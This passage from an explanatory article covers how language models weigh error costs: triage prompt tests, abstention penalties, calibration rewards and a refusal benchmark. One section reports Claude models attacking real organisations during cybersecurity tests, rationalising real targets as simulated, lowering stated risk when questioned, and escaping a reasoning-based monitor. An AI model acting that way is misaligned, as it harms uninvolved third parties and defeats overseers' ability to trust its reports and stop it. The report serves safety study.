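| Llama 70B, original | +0.71 | −0.24 | Pass |
| Qwen 32B, original | +0.46 | −0.67 | Pass |
| Qwen 7B, original | +0.27 | +0.27 | Fail |
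| Qwen 32B, "X-fold more serious" | −1.45 | +0.08 | Fail |

The smaller Qwen model moved towards HIGH by the same amount whichever error the larger number applied to, so it was responding to the number's size and not its meaning. In the last row, calling a missed diagnosis 20-fold instead of 2-fold more serious than an unnecessary alert should have raised the odds of HIGH, but it lowered them by more than three-quarters.

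The mirror test uses only two ratios on each side, so a model could pass it and still respond erratically at the ratios between them. The coherence test uses all five ratios (2, 3, 5, 10 and 20). For each patient it calculates Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of ratios whose answers are in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Five ratios make ten pairs, so nine in the right order and one in the wrong order give a tau of 0.8. The model's answers for a patient are coherent if tau is positive on both sides.

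The two combinations that passed the mirror test had coherent answers for 78 percent of patients with Llama and 85 percent with Qwen. Each of the other ten had coherent answers for at most 38 percent. Only 2 of the 12 combinations therefore responded correctly to the size of the costs, and both models failed when the same instruction was worded differently.

Neither test measures whether the response is large enough. In an ideal model trained with class weights, multiplying the weight by ten multiplies the odds of the costly class by ten, which adds 2.3 to the log-odds. The largest average change in the two passing combinations was 0.71. A model that answers in words doesn't have to follow that formula, but the difference suggests that even these two responded too weakly.

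### Age, size or lack of reasoning?

The triage study and the diabetes study used different patients, prompts and models, so their results could differ for several reasons. Model size seems to matter, since only the two larger open-weight models passed with at least one of the three wordings. But they failed with two of the three, so size alone was not enough.

The two DeepSeek V4 models date from 2026, yet without reasoning they hardly responded to the stated ratios, so a model's age explains less than it might seem to. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, provide more evidence from six small recent models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They tested the models on cases from 20 datasets before fine-tuning them to make better decisions. Each prompt gave the costs of both errors and asked for a probability and an action.

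When these models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their actions contradicted the probabilities they gave in the same responses. Larger models in this group did hardly any better. Writing out the reasoning first cut the error rate to between 5 and 8 percent for Gemma 4 12B, Qwen3.5 4B and Qwen3.5 9B. The other three still made errors in at least 15 percent of cases.

Lack of reasoning therefore probably explains much of the open-weight results, because Liu and colleagues allowed only a one-word answer. But reasoning isn't always necessary or sufficient. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios with very little of it, and the Claude models responded too weakly even at their highest reasoning setting.

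The triage study also expressed each priority in only two ways, as costs and as a threshold, so its success might not carry over to every phrasing a clinic could use. Running the mirror test on the newer models with the same patients and wordings, both with and without reasoning, would separate these explanations. Until someone does this, a clinic should test its own prompt by raising each cost in turn and checking that the decisions move in opposite directions.

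### Mistaking a real system for a simulation

The consequences of an error can also depend on whether a model's surroundings are real. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described each test as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

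Attacking a real organisation by mistake is far worse than stopping needlessly in a simulation. Stopping to check in a simulation wastes at most a test run, which in these cases lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Carrying on against a real target harms people who never agreed to take part, and the damage may be irreversible. If that mistake is 999 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the model should stop whenever the probability that the target is real is above 0.001. The instructions were a good reason to start with a low probability, but hardly one below 0.001.

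Anthropic found the most serious problems in the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. Investigators showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, and these copies judged 79 percent of it to be a sign of a real system. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly identified such signs in only about 1 percent of its steps. In 72 percent, it described what it found as part of the simulation, for example by treating outside systems' reactions to its actions as scripted. In the rest, it didn't address the question.

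The investigators also replayed parts of the incident with changes. When they added evidence at one point that the system was real, the model acknowledged that it might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. When told explicitly that the system was live on the public internet, the model stopped continuing by the same route, though in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

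In another replay, an investigator asked for the probability that the target was real, and the model answered 5 percent. When the investigator asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to "1 to 2%" or less and carried on. Both figures are well above a threshold of 0.001, and the model had received no new evidence, only a reminder of what was at stake. In 56 percent of all the follow-up conversations where the model had admitted some chance of harm, it responded to this question by declaring that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 percent. The small models in the study by Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues also changed their probabilities when the prompt introduced costs, although the evidence was the same.

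In another incident, an internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company, but when investigators replayed that moment, it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5 percent of replays. In a separate incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Better evidence that the company was real wouldn't have corrected this mistake, because the model was wrong about what it had permission to do.

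In July, Anthropic said the models had apparently attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation. It now considers that explanation too generous and attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuing the task. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

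Giving the research model a way to stop without penalty helped in some cases. Investigators changed its instructions so that it could end the task if the environment had failed. The model always gave up within four turns in replays that started where it lost its original target. In replays that started later, when it was deliberating about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40 percent of the time.

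Anthropic also checked whether its newer monitoring systems would have caught the incidents. Its live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. A safeguard can repeat a model's mistake if it relies on the model's own account to estimate the danger.

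## Training language models to weigh the cost of being wrong

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning on questions that have checkable answers. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A wrong answer gets the same reward as "I don't know", so the model gets the highest reward by always guessing.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that benchmarks also encourage models to guess when unsure. A first version appeared in September 2025 as *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Only one of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave very little. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still scored slightly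 higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

### The penalty that makes guessing unprofitable

Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L. If the model's answer has a probability q of being right, answering has an expected score of

q − L(1 − q),

which is above zero only when q > L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty should therefore be

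L = t / (1 − t).

This is the same threshold rule as the car's. A wrong answer is a false positive with a cost of L, and declining to give a right answer is a false negative with a cost of 1.

| Threshold t | Penalty L | Expected score at q = 0.6 | At q = 0.8 | At q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. They tested the idea on four models with a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it then judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have rejected it even though it prevented many errors. With a stated rule equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer,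 the safeguard raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30.

The models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, had found a weaker response in 11 earlier models, which typically abstained on fewer than 1 percent of questions even at a penalty of 100.

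### Training with a fixed penalty

Developers can also put the penalty in the training reward. *TruthRL* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Its training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If one answer is wrong and another is "I don't know", the usual reward scores both 0, so training favours neither. With the penalty, the wrong answer scores lower and training favours abstaining over it.

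Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate models with different penalties. On difficult problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4 to 2.75 percent, but the model then abstained on 34 percent of the problems. The last three columns below apply different penalties to their published rates:

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Score at penalty 0 | At penalty 1 | At penalty 10 |
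|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0.89 | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Among these three models, the most cautious is the best choice only if the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 7. Like class weights, a fixed penalty builds one operating point into the model, so a user who weighs errors differently needs a different model.

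A high penalty can also stop a model from learning. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on all of them. With a penalty of 10, abstention on the easier puzzles reached 97 percent early in training, then fell to about 10 percent as the model learned which ones it could solve.

*KARL* (2026) describes how such an "abstention trap" forms. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the reward favours abstaining before the model has found the right answers. Once every response in a group is "I don't know", all the rewards are equal and learning stops.

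The same reward for abstaining can affect two models very differently. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested several such rewards on multiple-choice medical questions. At a reward of 0.3, a small Granite model abstained on every question. A larger Qwen model abstained on 41 percent and answered 10.3 percent wrongly, down from 32.5 percent wrong at the lowest reward. The developer has to check what each model learned, because the penalty formula gives only the ideal behaviour.

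### Rewarding accurate confidence

The alternative is to reward the model for stating how likely its answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model states a confidence of c, the reward is

y − (c − y)².

The second term is the Brier score, a proper loss. A wrong answer gets −0.81 at a confidence of 0.9 and −0.01 at a confidence of 0.1.

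A model might seem able to exploit this reward by giving answers that are certainly wrong, with a confidence of 0. But for an answer with a probability q of being right, the expected reward is highest at c = q, where it equals

q − q(1 − q) = q².

An answer that is 60 percent likely to be right therefore scores 0.36 on average, one that is 30 percent likely scores 0.09, and a deliberately wrong one scores 0. The model does best by giving its most probable answer and stating the true probability that it is right.

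Log loss, which is also proper, doesn't work in place of the Brier score. An answer with a 50 percent chance of being right, given with 50 percent confidence, would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would get 0, so the model would earn a higher expected reward by answering wrongly on purpose unless it had an answer that was at least about 65 percent likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with proper losses whose values are suitably bounded.

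They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets:

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other datasets | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Usual reward, then a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
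| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence helped much less, lowering its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34.

Damani and colleagues trained the separate confidence model after the main model was finished, and it achieved much of the same improvement. In their mathematics tests, its ECE matched RLCR's at 0.10, and it separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. Its drawback is that it requires training and running a second large model. These results support training for accurate probabilities, but they don't show that the main model has to produce them itself.

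### One penalty or all of them

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, show how the two kinds of reward are related. Suppose a system answers whenever c is at least t, and scores 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. These scores have the same ratio as a reward of 1 and a penalty of t / (1 − t). Adding up the score over every threshold gives

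∫ (y − t) dt, from t = 0 to t = c, which equals cy − c²/2.

This is exactly half of the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore trains the model for all thresholds equally, while a fixed penalty trains it for one. Buja and colleagues drew the same contrast between squared error and a loss tailored to a single threshold.

Their argument for tailoring has some support. On MATH, Mohamadi and colleagues compared their fixed-penalty models with an RLCR-style model whose stated confidence determined whether it answered. Both did equally well when errors carried no penalty, and the fixed-penalty models did better at every other penalty, especially high ones. But the user needs a separate fixed-penalty model for each penalty.

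He and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both by training a single model to follow a threshold stated in the prompt. An earlier attempt had produced a model that behaved the same at every threshold. They trace much of this failure to the way GRPO normalizes rewards, which is to subtract the group's average reward and then divide by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight responses are wrong and four are abstentions. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are −1 and 0, which normalize to −1 and +1. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are −9 and 0, which also normalize to −1 and +1. The training signal is identical, so the model can't learn from it that an error is nine times as bad in the second case.

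They left out the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds to stop the largest penalties from dominating training. At a threshold of 0.9, the rewards for right and wrong answers start at 1 and −9 and end at 0.1 and −0.9. The ratio between them stays the same, so the scaling doesn't change the ideal decision.

As the accuracy requested in the prompt rose from 10 to 90 percent, the smaller of their two models, with 4 billion parameters, now raised its abstention rate from 19 to 49 percent, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68 to 81 percent. That accuracy was still well short of 90 percent, mainly because the model did poorly on obscure facts. When He and colleagues put the division back, the model abstained about equally often at every threshold.

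The comparison with RLCR was mixed. With the smaller model, the new method's score averaged 0.214 over the thresholds, and RLCR's averaged 0.235. With a model of 30 billion parameters, the averages were 0.261 for the new method and 0.236 for RLCR. Each figure comes from a single training run. He and colleagues also applied the thresholds directly to RLCR's stated confidence, without recalibrating it on held-out questions, so the test doesn't include the strongest version of a separate decision rule.

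### Teaching only the cost rule

In their October 2026 study of coherent decisions, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues instead trained the model to act on its probabilities without changing them.

The researchers took ten cases from each of 20 public datasets, on subjects such as finance, medicine, education and equipment failure, and wrote each case in prose. One describes a student who has passed none of nine courses. They first asked the model for the probability of the event five times, without mentioning any decision, and used the average as its reference probability. In a new conversation, they gave it the same facts along with the costs, and asked for a probability and an action.

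The costs came in five pairs:

| Cost of a false positive | Cost of a false negative | Decision threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.909 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.833 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.091 |

Each pair appeared in eight framings: an intervention, an insurance purchase, a bet, a trade, two choices between a certain payment and an uncertain one, a ratio of losses, and a ratio of rewards. None stated the threshold. With two repetitions, this made 16,000 prompts.

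The design separates two failures. Suppose a model's reference probability that a student will drop out is 0.15, and the threshold for offering support is 0.091. If the model gives 0.15 again but doesn't offer support, it has misapplied the costs. If it instead gives 0.05 and doesn't offer support, its decision follows from that probability, but the costs have changed a probability that should depend only on the evidence.

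All six small models had both problems. Their direct answers often contradicted the probabilities they stated, and introducing the costs shifted those probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24, after allowing for random variation between responses. A shift of 0.2 is enough to raise a probability from zero to above the threshold of 0.167.

To fine-tune the models, Yamin and colleagues wrote example answers that gave the reference probability and the action with the lowest expected cost at that probability. They never used the real outcomes as targets, so the training taught the models how to use a probability but not how to estimate one more accurately. In one version of the training, the answers were short. In another, they included written reasoning and the cost calculation.

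Short-answer training reduced the shift in probabilities to between 0.02 and 0.12 and made decisions more consistent in every test. The improvement in decisions carried over well to datasets not seen in training, but less well to unfamiliar framings. When training left out a whole type of framing, such as both the bet and the trade, 16 to 43 percent of decisions still contradicted the models' stated probabilities.

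Training on written calculations gave the most consistent decisions. The three strongest models made errors in fewer than 2 percent of cases with familiar framings. But with unfamiliar types of framing, three of the six models did worse than they had before fine-tuning, when the researchers had only asked them to reason first. Learning the calculation for one kind of payoff didn't ensure that a model could recognise the same problem in another form.

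To test how models handle missing costs, the researchers also replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as a statement that the student's support session takes 45 minutes. The correct response is to give a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. When models without fine-tuning answered directly, they identified which costs, if any, were missing in only 11 to 43 percent of cases. Short-answer training on this task raised the figure to between 85 and 99.7 percent, but the trained models still misapplied the costs in 12 to 27 percent of cases that included both costs.

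Yamin and colleagues therefore divided the work between two models. The first checks whether a case gives both costs and stops if it doesn't. Otherwise, it passes the case to the second, which they had trained on written calculations. This system was the most accurate option for five of the six base models, handling 88 to 99 percent of cases correctly. For the smallest Gemma model, it was slightly less accurate than the first model alone.

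This training makes decisions coherent but not necessarily accurate, because it preserves any miscalibration in the reference probabilities. Recalibrating those probabilities before fine-tuning might help, but the study didn't include this step. When the costs are available as numbers, a developer can avoid both failures by leaving the costs out of the prompt and applying the threshold outside the model. The training is more useful when the costs are in free text or might be missing.

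### When nobody states the costs

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. Someone who asks about a medicine dose expects the model to treat a mistake as worse than one in a practice algebra problem.

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang et al., 2026) tests this with 15,000 questions. Half have answers that the evaluators can check, and half call for a refusal, a correction or a request for more information. To estimate how serious an error on each question would be, the researchers showed language models four questions at a time and asked which wrong answer would have the worst consequences and which the mildest. They used a statistical model to combine these choices into a single scale, and set the severity of an error on the median question at 2, which put the others between 0.07 and 105.

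A right answer or an appropriate refusal scores 1, and a wrong answer scores −L, where L is the cost for that question. Refusing a question that has an answer scores −R, because the user has to look for help elsewhere. For such a question, if the model's answer has a probability q of being right, answering is at least as good as refusing when q − L(1 − q) ≥ −R, or

q ≥ (L − R) / (1 + L).

Lei and colleagues set R at 2, which makes the threshold 0.5 for a question with a cost of 5 and 0.86 for one with a cost of 20. At the median cost of 2, the threshold is zero, so the model should attempt any such question that has an answer.

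Their overall measure, UtilityAUC, runs from 0 to 1. It ranks a model's responses, replaces the lowest-ranked ones with refusals, and averages the total score over every possible cut-off. In the main comparison, the ranking depended only on whether the model had answered or refused. These are five of the 20 models they tested:

| Model | Right answers, where one exists | Refusals, where appropriate | UtilityAUC |
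|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 0.779 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 59.8% | 59.5% | 0.635 |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave the most right answers of the 20 models but had a lower UtilityAUC than the older GPT-5 because it answered many questions that it should have refused. Its readiness to answer helped in subjects where errors had minor consequences and hurt where the consequences were more serious. Turning on reasoning had a similar effect in the four models tested. It raised accuracy on answerable questions by 7 to 18 points, but the models refused less often when they should have, and UtilityAUC changed by between −0.06 and +0.03.

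The benchmark's design partly explains this pattern. Half of its questions should be refused, which is probably a far larger share than in ordinary use, so cautious models score higher than they would in many services. The ranking was fairly stable for values of R from 0.5 to 4 but changed substantially at 16 and above, where unnecessary refusals are penalized much more heavily.

Telling models to consider the risk before answering had mixed results:

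| Model | No extra instruction | Reminder that it may refuse | Instruction to consider the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.606 | 0.727 | 0.749 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.663 | 0.768 | 0.666 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.621 | 0.748 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.630 | 0.699 | 0.642 |

The simple reminder helped all four models considerably. The instruction about risk helped more than the reminder for only one model, and barely improved two. The researchers obtained the costs by comparing four questions, which may be easier than judging the consequences of one question in isolation.

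Those costs are uncertain. Lei and colleagues asked 25 graduate students to make the same kind of comparison for 1,500 of the questions, and the students' ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the models'. That is good evidence that the models put the questions in a broadly sensible order. But a rank correlation can't show that an error with a cost of 100 is 50 times as bad as the median one, and the threshold depends on that ratio. Most of the models that judged the costs were also among the 20 being tested.

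A developer could use these costs as training penalties, one for each question, much as Scott weighted each charity letter by the donation at stake. Mistakes in the costs would then affect what the model learned.
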